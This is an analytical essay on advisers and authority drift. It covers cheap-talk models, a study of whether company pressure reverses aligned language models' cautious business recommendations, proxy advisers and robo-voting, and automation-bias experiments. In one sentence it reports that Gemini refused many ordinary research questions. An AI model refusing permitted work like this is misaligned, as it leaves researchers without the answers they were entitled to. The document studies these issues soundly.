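A sensible principal allows for her adviser's slant. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) modelled what happens when both sides know this. Suppose the purchasing manager must decide how many days' stock of seals to keep. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the assistant knows it. He gets the blame for shortages, so he always wants ten days more than is right. If she believed his figures, he would add ten. She would learn to subtract ten, so he would add twenty, and no exact figure would remain believable.

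A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose "low" means that the right number is below 30 and "high" means that it is above. If he says "low", she keeps 15 days' stock, and if he says "high", she keeps 65, which are the middles of the two ranges. When the right number is exactly 30, he would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When it is below 30 he prefers the result of saying "low", and when it is above 30 he prefers the result of saying "high", so he has no reason to lie. In general, the number of grades he can credibly use is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1, where b is his bias as a fraction of the whole range.

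| Extra days he wants | Grades he can credibly report | Her typical error on his advice | Typical error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 days | 2 days |
| 5 | 3 | 13 days | 5 days |
| 10 | 2 | 18 days | 10 days |
| 25 | 1 (no information) | 29 days | 25 days |

The typical error is the root mean square, which fits the model's assumption that losses grow with the square of the error.

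The assistant can't push up the average stock in this model. She keeps 50 days' worth on average, which is the right average, and his slant makes his advice less precise, which hurts them both. This limits the power of advisers whose interests everyone knows. The loss of precision also gives the principal a reason to hand over the decision, because in every row she would do better to let him choose. Dessein's condition for delegation, that preferences be close enough, comes from this comparison.

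Principals can't discount advice for a slant they don't know about, and the directors in Pettigrew's study may have been in that position. Even knowing about the slant may not be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of the jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimate came out high. When the experimenters disclosed this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators discounted the advice too little to make up for it.

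Discounting also fails when there is no bias to correct for. McCormack had no evident wish to mislead anyone about Crater, and a listener who allowed for his bias would still not have learned the range over which the model had been tested. Discounting can't restore a missing option either. Crawford and Sobel's principal can choose to keep any number of days' stock, but a manager who receives only four of five bids can't choose the fifth, however little she trusts the person who removed it.

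### Software in the adviser's place

Companies now use AI models to sort incoming cases, propose courses of action and compress long documents, which gives the models the role that the clerk, the official and the assistant had. Trumpler and colleagues describe a scale of autonomy; at its highest level, the agent also interprets the goal, though the person still owns it.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements asks which recommendations a company can get from such a model. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. A company can then change its prompts and workflow but not the training. Park calls the range of recommendations still within reach the behavioural feasible set. Formally, it contains every pattern of answers within a fixed distance of the model's answers to a neutral question, measured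 by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

To reverse a recommendation, the company has to move the model from its usual answer past the 50% mark. If the model gives that answer with probability p when the question is neutral, the distance to be covered is

−½ ln[4p(1−p)]

This comes to 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A model that nearly always gives the same advice is therefore much harder to change than one that usually does.

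Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Each dilemma had a cautious option in line with vendors' published aims and another that served the company's commercial interests. Park posed each dilemma neutrally and then with pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers to each version. The table counts reversals only where the model initially favoured the cautious option.

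| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The choice of vendor mattered most when a decision affected outsiders. GPT-5 mini changed its majority answer in 78% of the pressured cases of this kind, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Neither model changed its majority answer in any case about physical safety or honesty. Park left Google's Gemini out of the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the questions.

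In a second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. After alignment, the share of rankings that put shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The groups' weights were almost as unequal as before, so alignment had changed whom the model favoured without making it even-handed. A company that asked only the aligned version would have no way of knowing that the model had previously favoured shareholders.

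The Llama comparison is the firmest part of the evidence, because only the later training differs between the two versions. But it probably overstates how flexible the original was. In the ten dilemmas where the original favoured caution, it did so only 58% of the time on average, and with 50 answers per question, a slight push or chance could bring that share below half. Park also concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, which goes beyond what the experiment tested. The prompts were kept simple to bring out the models' default behaviour, and a company that supplied detailed policies and reasons might have more success. And in a case like the food plant, many managers would want an adviser that kept recommending caution.

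The study measures recommendations, which a manager can still reject. Park suggests, without testing it, that some companies may prefer to accept them. When departments disagree about safety and speed, a model that always favours one side lets them avoid the argument, and over time they may lose the ability to settle such disputes among themselves.

### One adviser, many principals

Some of the human cases apply to software better than others. Barley's finding fits well, since the manager's grasp of a tool when it arrives will affect how much of the decision she keeps. Mechanic's attendants and Crozier's maintenance workers fit less well, because they were protecting a bargaining position, which software used for purchasing doesn't have, though its vendor does. A vendor that doesn't disclose how it trained a model, or which priorities it trained the model to follow, keeps its customers dependent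 on it, much as Crozier saw in the tobacco factories.

A model's slant is easier to measure than a human assistant's. Anyone can put the same case to a model 50 times with one fact changed, as Park did, whereas a person would notice the repetition. Crawford and Sobel's assistant also adjusts when the manager starts discounting what he tells her, but a model with fixed training does not add twenty days because she has begun to subtract ten. A simple correction may therefore work better on software, at least until the vendor changes the model or the model starts adapting its answers to what she seems to want. Because models change, Park advises companies to repeat the tests after every update.

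The larger difference is scale. Suppose that three pump makers each have an assistant who wrongly drops a sound foundry 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the foundry loses all three customers in one case out of 1,000. If all three companies use one model that makes the same mistake for each of them, it loses all three in one case out of ten. The foundry loses the same number of customers on average, but it loses them together, and each company sees only its own ordinary-looking decision. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), showed that firms can make worse choices overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any alternative that one of them could use alone.

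Checking one model's advice against another's would have revealed little in Park's experiment. When asked the neutral questions, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the cautious option every time in all 20 dilemmas, so a manager who compared them would have taken their agreement for confirmation. Shareholder voting offers a human precedent for such widely shared advice, because a few firms advise many investment funds on how to vote.

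## Proxy advisers and the votes of investment funds

The shareholders of a US company vote every year on who sits on its board, regularly on what it pays its executives, and in some years on a merger or a proposal from another shareholder. Few attend the meeting, so they vote by proxy, which means sending instructions in advance. *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Copland, Larcker and Tayan, 2018) reports that institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds own 70% of the shares in US public companies and vote 91% of what they own, while individuals vote 29% of theirs. By those figures, institutions cast nearly nine votes in ten.

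People who save through a fund usually leave the voting of its shares to the firm that manages it. That firm is the principal here, although it votes shares bought with other people's money. The intermediary is a proxy adviser, a company that researches each ballot and recommends how to vote. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have about 90% of the US market.

### How voting became a duty and then a service

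*Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) traces the duty to vote back to a 1974 law that required pension managers to use their votes in the interest of the plan's members. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, required fund managers to adopt written voting policies and mutual funds to publish every vote. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, says in his speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that managers gradually took all this to mean they should vote on everything.

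Studying every vote carefully is rarely worth the expense for an investment fund. Suppose a fund owns 0.1% of a company worth $5.5 billion. If a better board raised the company's value by 1%, the fund would gain $55,000, but its vote makes a difference only when the other votes are almost evenly split. The fund may own shares in thousands of such companies. Like the partners in Aghion and Tirole's model, it has reason to leave the research to others. A proxy adviser can study a ballot once and sell the result to many clients. ISS has more than 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300.

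The advisers also sell voting software that fills in a fund's ballot with their recommended votes and can submit it without anyone at the fund reviewing it. Automatically following an adviser like this is called robo-voting.

The SEC encouraged managers to hand over some votes by indicating, in letters it has since withdrawn, that a manager with a conflict of interest could avoid the problem by leaving the vote to a proxy adviser. Managers then began to do the same with ordinary votes, and Daly concedes that "we did not step in quickly enough". This resembles what happened at the pump company. Somebody approved the exception for conflicts, the subscription and the automatic ballot, but in Daly's account nobody decided that two companies should settle ordinary votes for a large part of the market.

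Paul Rose, of Ohio State University, counted 114 institutions that voted with one of the two advisers at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. Together they managed about $5 trillion. Lux and colleagues point out that about 95% of ballot items are routine ones on which nearly everyone agrees, so high agreement alone proves little. But even if all these institutions' disagreements fell on the remaining 5%, they still voted with their adviser on about nine in ten contested items.

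It is unclear whether robo-voting is spreading. Shu (2020) estimated that the share of ISS's mutual fund customers who robo-voted rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. *New Report Quantifies Upshot of Institutional Investor "Robovoters"* (2021), from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, said the practice had been subsiding since new guidance came out in 2019. Both may be right, since Shu's figures end two years before the guidance.

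### Influence or shared opinion

A fund that votes with ISS may simply agree with it. In 2010 and 2011, executive pay plans that ISS backed won 93.2% of the vote on average, and plans that it opposed won 68.9%. ISS's recommendations may have caused this gap of 24 percentage points, or ISS and investors may both have opposed plans because they were bad. ISS has argued that the correlation reflects principles it shares with many investors.

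*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) separates the two explanations with a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just on either side of a cutoff. In those years ISS first checked each company's total return to shareholders (the change in the share price plus dividends) over one year and over three. If both figures were below the industry median, ISS examined the pay plan in depth. Otherwise it was likely to approve the plan without much analysis. A company just below the cutoff was therefore more likely to get a negative recommendation than one just above it, although the two had performed almost equally well and, on average, paid their executives in much the same way. A sudden drop in shareholder support at the cutoff would have to come from ISS.

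On Malenko and Shen's charts, the chance of a negative recommendation rises by about 20 percentage points at the line, and average support falls by about 5. Only a fifth of the companies got a different recommendation because of the line, so those companies must account for the whole fall. The effect of one negative recommendation is therefore

5 ÷ 0.20 = 25 percentage points

A formal estimate from the 403 votes closest to the line also gives about 25. Malenko and Shen found no such drop in 2012 pay votes or in votes on directors, where ISS's rule did not apply. The companies' pay practices and other characteristics did not change abruptly at the line either. A company could hardly have arranged to land on the right side of the line, because the median depended on the returns of every other company in its industry.

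The result is almost the same as the raw gap, so shared opinion seems to explain very little of it. Malenko and Shen suggest that ISS may have applied general rules while large investors studied each company, so their opinions would be unrelated. The effect was stronger where many institutions held small stakes or traded often, which fits the calculation of the $55,000 gain.

Their estimate covers one kind of vote, over two years, at companies near their industry's median. It measures the effect on votes rather than on whether pay plans pass. Of the 256 pay plans that ISS opposed, 227 passed anyway, although companies often change their pay practices when a fifth of the votes go against them. The method also can't show how the funds decided. A manager who was convinced by ISS's analysis adds as much to the 25 points as one who followed the recommendation without reading the analysis, but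 the first manager still made the decision. When Malenko and Shen (2018) sent the paper to the SEC, they noted that it does not evaluate whether the influence is good or bad.

In *The proxy advisory industry*, Shu worked out which adviser each fund had hired from the format of its published votes, which depends on the software the fund uses. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against that director. The figure for Glass Lewis was 13 points. Funds may hire an adviser they already agree with, but an earlier version of the study also followed fund families that changed software. Agreement with ISS on contested director elections rose by 22% among the 32 families that moved to it and fell by 20% among the 46 that left.

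Some funds buy advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis. Those that voted through ISS's software agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those that voted through Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 percentage points more often. Both groups could read both firms' recommendations, so the difference probably arose because it was convenient to accept a ballot that was already filled in. This is better evidence of robo-voting than a high rate of agreement alone, although a fund might also choose the software of the adviser it prefers.

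The largest managers are more independent. Lux and colleagues cite figures from BlackRock, the biggest of them, showing that in the 2016 and 2017 seasons ISS recommended voting for more than 70% of shareholder proposals, while four of the largest managers supported between 14% and 33%. Lux and colleagues conclude that smaller institutions follow ISS because they can't do the analysis themselves. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since large managers may also vote differently because they want different things or do business with the companies concerned.

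### Who sets the policy

The advisers reply that their clients decide. ISS's general counsel has said that about 86% of the shares it processed in 2022 belonged to clients with their own voting policies. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) found in Glass Lewis's internal data that about 80% of funds had a custom policy, and that the advice they received differed from Glass Lewis's standard recommendations on more than 20% of ballots.

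A custom policy might require the adviser to support every proposal for an independent chair. The adviser then applies the rule at each company and fills in the ballot. If the manager chose the rule deliberately, this is open delegation within limits, even if nobody at the fund looks at the individual votes.

Custom policies make a fund's agreement with its adviser hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues, who could see which ballots were submitted automatically, found that on environmental, social and governance proposals, the automatic votes of funds with custom policies departed from the adviser's standard recommendation in as many as half of cases. Anyone who measured only agreement with the standard recommendation would conclude that these funds considered each vote carefully and independently, when they had put that care into the policy before the season started. Such funds may also use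 their time better, since their rate of manual voting rises more sharply at contentious meetings than that of funds without custom policies.

Lux and colleagues argue that an adviser imposes one view on all its clients, and they use the medical device maker AtriCure as an example. In 2024 the company asked its shareholders to protect its officers from certain lawsuits. ISS recommended voting for the change and Glass Lewis against it, on the same facts. Lux and colleagues say that Glass Lewis applied a single judgement to all of its roughly 1,300 clients, but Hu and colleagues' figures contradict this, since most of the funds had their own policies.

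The complaint is stronger for the remaining fifth, whose automatic votes mostly follow the standard recommendation. They come closest to authority drift, though some may have skipped a custom policy because they already agreed with the adviser. Even a custom policy needs someone to interpret it in cases its author did not foresee, and a fund with few staff may adopt a ready-made one.

Critics doubt that the advisers' interests match their clients' closely enough. Daly objects that advisers influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock", so they bear none of the loss from a bad vote. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) presents a theoretical model that raises another concern. In the model, shareholders will pay more for advice when a vote is close, so an adviser gains by recommending against the option that looked more likely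 to win. The adviser also profits from keeping its research reports accurate and unbiased, so a fund is safer reading the report than copying the recommendation.

ISS also sells consulting to companies while advising investors how to vote on those companies' ballots. Lux and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Tao Li, who found that ISS became tougher on its probable consulting clients after Glass Lewis began covering them. Li had to infer who the clients were, because ISS does not publish a list. If he inferred correctly, ISS had been lenient with its clients until investors could compare its advice with another adviser's.

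But investors influence the advisers too. Shu found that an adviser is more likely to change its recommendation, on a particular director or on a broad issue such as climate, after many investors have voted the other way. This keeps the advisers from straying far from their clients as a group. It does less for a client with unusual views, or for one that always votes as the adviser recommends and so gives it nothing to respond to.

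### The break with the advisers

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors* (2025), an executive order that targets ISS and Glass Lewis by name. According to *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen, 2026), the order directs federal regulators to reconsider the rules on proxy advice, enforce the laws against fraud, and assess whether fund managers broke their duty to clients by following recommendations on matters such as diversity or the environment. The last instruction puts pressure on fund managers, since a subscription to proxy advice once seemed to prove diligence but might now count against them. A court ruling has limited the SEC's power to regulate the advisers directly, but other agencies are involved. In August 2026 the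 Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not act against ISS, as Law360 reported in *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management told its staff that it had stopped relying on outside proxy advisers for votes at US companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an internal AI tool. Later that month, Wells Fargo dropped ISS for an internal platform that runs on technology from Broadridge, a company that distributes and processes proxy votes. Glass Lewis had already announced that it would end its standard recommendations in 2027 and tailor its advice to each client's priorities.

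Lux and colleagues welcome Broadridge's approach because the company supplies information and makes no recommendations. That removes one source of influence, but someone still has to choose which facts to extract from a long document, as the engineers and managers did with the Columbia analysis. Broadridge reports that its AI is 95% accurate before a person reviews the data, so without that review about one item in twenty would be wrong.

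The first voting season after these changes gave no clear sign that ISS had lost influence. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) compared votes at the large companies in the S&P 500. In the table below, the gap is the difference in average support between items ISS favoured and items it opposed. In the two rows on shareholders' proposals, the first pair of figures gives the share that ISS backed.

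| Type of vote | ISS against management, 2025 and 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 9.2%, then 8.3% | 26 points, then 28 |
| Shareholders' social proposals | 15%, then 13% | 18 points, then 24 |
| Shareholders' governance proposals | 55%, then 66% | 35 points, then 23 |
| Directors with no rival candidate | 2.5%, then 3% | 13.3 points, then 12.6 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. The table also shows that the gap grew where ISS disagreed with management less often and shrank where it disagreed more often. If ISS now opposes only the worst pay plans, those plans would lose more votes even if nobody listened to ISS, so the gap could widen even as ISS's influence fell. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) puts the gap on pay at 21 points across the roughly 3,000 companies in the Russell 3000 index, and warns that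 this is a correlation.

Others saw more change. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Arthur Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) reports that the shareholder blocs whose votes companies could once predict with some confidence are breaking up. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%, its highest level in recent years. Neither finding separates out the managers who dropped their advisers, and the two best-known cases would be hard to detect in market-wide averages.

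### What changed at JPMorgan

JPMorgan had stopped using the proxy advisers' recommendations before January. The Business Times, in *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, reports that the switch to AI also ended its use of their vote-management services. The switch may therefore have changed few or no votes in 2026.

Accounts differ on how much authority Proxy IQ has. In the internal memo, which The Daily Upside quotes in *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026), JPMorgan describes a research tool that "aggregates and analyzes" data from more than 3,000 company meetings. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that it will also give portfolio managers recommendations, which was previously ISS's job. The law firm Paul Weiss writes that JPMorgan will rely on AI tools to make voting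 decisions, which would mean that Proxy IQ replaces the voter.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) assign voting decisions to people. Fixed rules cover some votes, and staff must document any exception. Votes on executive pay, mergers and contested elections are decided case by case. An administrator either settles such a vote in line with similar past votes or passes it to the portfolio managers, and a committee may review their recommendations. For US companies, the staff who decide may consult only in-house research.

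JPMorgan still leaves some votes to outsiders. Under the same guidelines, an outside voting service may decide how to vote shares that only index-tracking portfolios hold, and it decides every vote for one group of index strategies. JPMorgan may also hand over a vote when it has a conflict of interest, for instance because its bankers are advising the company. The SEC's old letters allowed this use of outside advisers.

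The commentary *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) suggests that JPMorgan may be making itself the new gatekeeper. Little has changed for the people whose money it manages, because JPMorgan already held their votes. The change is larger between JPMorgan and ISS, because JPMorgan has taken back control of policy and research. It writes the rules, owns the tool and can inspect and alter it, and it no longer relies for US votes on a firm that also sells consulting to the companies on the ballot.

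Its staff may not decide the individual votes, though. J.P. Morgan Asset Management has said its stewardship team has more than 30 people. If they divided 3,000 US meetings equally, each would have about 100, many of them in the spring, on top of their work in other countries. Portfolio managers and analysts help, but for most ballots somebody must be relying on a rule or a summary. If Proxy IQ writes the summary, it is in the same position from which the assistant at the pump company came to choose the suppliers.

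JPMorgan could settle much of this with records of how often its staff vote against Proxy IQ's suggestions on contested items, and why. The documented exceptions won't show this because they are departures from the written guidelines, and a vote can follow the guidelines but go against the tool's suggestion, or the reverse. It would also help to know who approves changes to the tool. The committee reviews the guidelines every year, but a new model or a reworded prompt could shift as many votes as a new guideline. If no one reviews those changes, whoever maintains the software is deciding part of the voting policy.

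Another clue is how often JPMorgan's portfolio teams vote differently from one another, as the guidelines allow. If they did so less often after Proxy IQ began giving them all the same analysis, while their investment views stayed as varied as before, the tool would probably be determining some of their votes. The public voting records can show part of this. A more direct test, which only JPMorgan can run, would be to change only the tool's recommendation and see whether the vote changes with it.

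## Automation bias and its opposite

Psychologists have long run experiments that change only the recommendation and check whether the decision follows. Since the 1990s, researchers have had people use software that is usually right, made it wrong a few times, and counted how often people followed the wrong advice. People who follow wrong advice they could easily have checked have let the software make that decision. Other experiments have found people ignoring correct advice, which matters just as much for whether authority tends to move to software or stay where it was.

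### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's recommendations and warnings instead of checking other available information. Acting on wrong advice is a commission error. The purchasing manager makes one if she signs with the foundry the software recommends while a notice of the foundry's insolvency is in the same file. An omission error is missing a problem because the software gave no warning, as when she overlooks a supplier's expired safety certificate. Both errors count as automation bias only if she had the evidence within reach. If the insolvency notice was not in the file, she was misinformed rather than biased.

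The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". This definition fits some commission errors well but omission errors less well, because a person who never looked at the certificate had no contradictory information to discount.

Complacency is watching an automated system less closely than the task requires. It concerns attention rather than decisions, so a manager who has stopped opening the files is complacent even if every recommendation that month is right.

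Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand, wherever that number came from. Suppose the manager would have guessed that a foundry needs 60 days to deliver, but the software forecasts 40 and she settles on 50. She may have thought hard about the question, but the forecast still moved her estimate toward 40.

Justified trust is harder to distinguish from automation bias. It means relying on advice to the degree warranted by its accuracy and the effort of checking it, as the manager does in Aghion and Tirole's model when she approves a proposal she has not investigated. Justified trust also leads to commission errors, because any imperfect adviser is sometimes wrong, so a single error is weak evidence of bias. It helps to know whether checking would have taken almost no effort, and whether the person did better or worse across all the cases than she would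 have alone.

### The flight simulator

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s while studying cockpits, where computers had begun to diagnose faults and give pilots instructions. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one of their experiments, which compared people doing the same job with and without such help.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also watched four gauges and a map and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

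| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid obeyed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six. They still did better overall, with about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on events where the aid failed. If those rates held, the aid would have helped students overall until it failed on about one event in five.

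So relying on the aid was a good policy on the whole, but the students erred by not also glancing at gauges they knew to be accurate. Overrating the aid does not explain this, since on average they thought it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals behaved similarly. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which the warning system gave a false message of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered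 that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, which makes the shutdowns hard to defend as caution.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not change the number of errors, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside each instruction. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not help significantly either. Explaining the two errors in advance reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

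That difference makes sense if the two errors depend partly on attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and argued that the two overlap. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling, and so misses whatever the machine misses. He may also follow a wrong instruction because he did not check the gauges, or looked at them without taking in what they showed. If he knows about commission errors, he may be more likely to check when an instruction appears, but he has no such cue when the software fails to report an event.

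Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that the right training can reduce it by about a third, at least over a few short flights. For authority drift, the important point in Parasuraman and Manzey's account is that people can lose control of a decision without deciding to defer, merely by attending to something else.

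### How often people take wrong advice now

AI models now advise on harder questions than which button to press. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI model's estimates shown to them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit each.

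The AI model reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a patient's treatment may depend on which side of a threshold the estimate falls. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the experts and the model were on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been correct alone moved to the wrong side with the model, while in 29 an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side with it.

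The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the model was right and no such error was possible, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice. But nobody estimated the images twice without the AI model, and an expert who misses by about 14 points on average will sometimes land on the other side of the line at a second attempt even without advice.

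Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the model's figure pulled the experts' estimates. They treated the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

An expert who estimated 20% alone, saw the model's 40% and then said 30% would have a w of 0.5. A statistical model in which the two weights did not have to add up to 1 estimated them at 0.44 for the advice and 0.55 for the expert's own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable when the adviser is honest and independent, so the experts' average reliance could equally be reasonable. The experts also moved towards the model's figure when it was poor, though by less, which is better evidence of bias.

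Soldiers may have to judge a target within seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public answers came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), from which Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

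In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may account for the gap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested source as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them.

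Other explanations are possible. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so it is hard to call this a bias. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI algorithm, which suggests that whatever protected them made them less easily swayed by advice in general.

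In the largest of the recent experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each paired with a figure that the researchers had made up or copied but presented as an AI system's. Four of the last seven figures were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

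People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors than people who only had to mark the error. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this as evidence that people rely more on AI when correcting it takes effort. But the people who had to enter the figure also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group. After adjusting for the participants' characteristics, Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. The extra work made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong.

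The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke rules they had just learned about what counts as an emission. Since everyone saw the supposed AI figures, the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made without them. Someone who accepted a wrong figure because they misunderstood the rule might well have chosen the same figure on their own.

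### Ignoring good advice

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people could earn money by relying either on an algorithm's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

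Such distrust can be as dangerous as automation bias. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed them.

The most detailed evidence from professionals comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz had radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The clinical history improved their diagnoses, but on average the model's predictions did not.

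Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker who combines all the evidence correctly, and found that the radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both readings were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow causes a radiologist and the model to make the same mistake, their agreement is little evidence that they are right, but a radiologist who treats the prediction as a second opinion becomes more certain than she should be. The same person can therefore give too little weight to advice that contradicts her judgment and still rely too much on advice that supports it.

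Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI model, and rarely to a radiologist using the model. Evidence that people resist algorithms can therefore become an argument for taking decisions away from those people. A hospital that followed this advice would at least delegate openly, and someone would have to choose which cases the model decides.

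The cadet experiment is less clear evidence of aversion than its figures suggest. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so this would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The scoring probably made this rate look much higher than it was. People counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it therefore seems to have counted as rejecting the advice.

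### What pushes people each way

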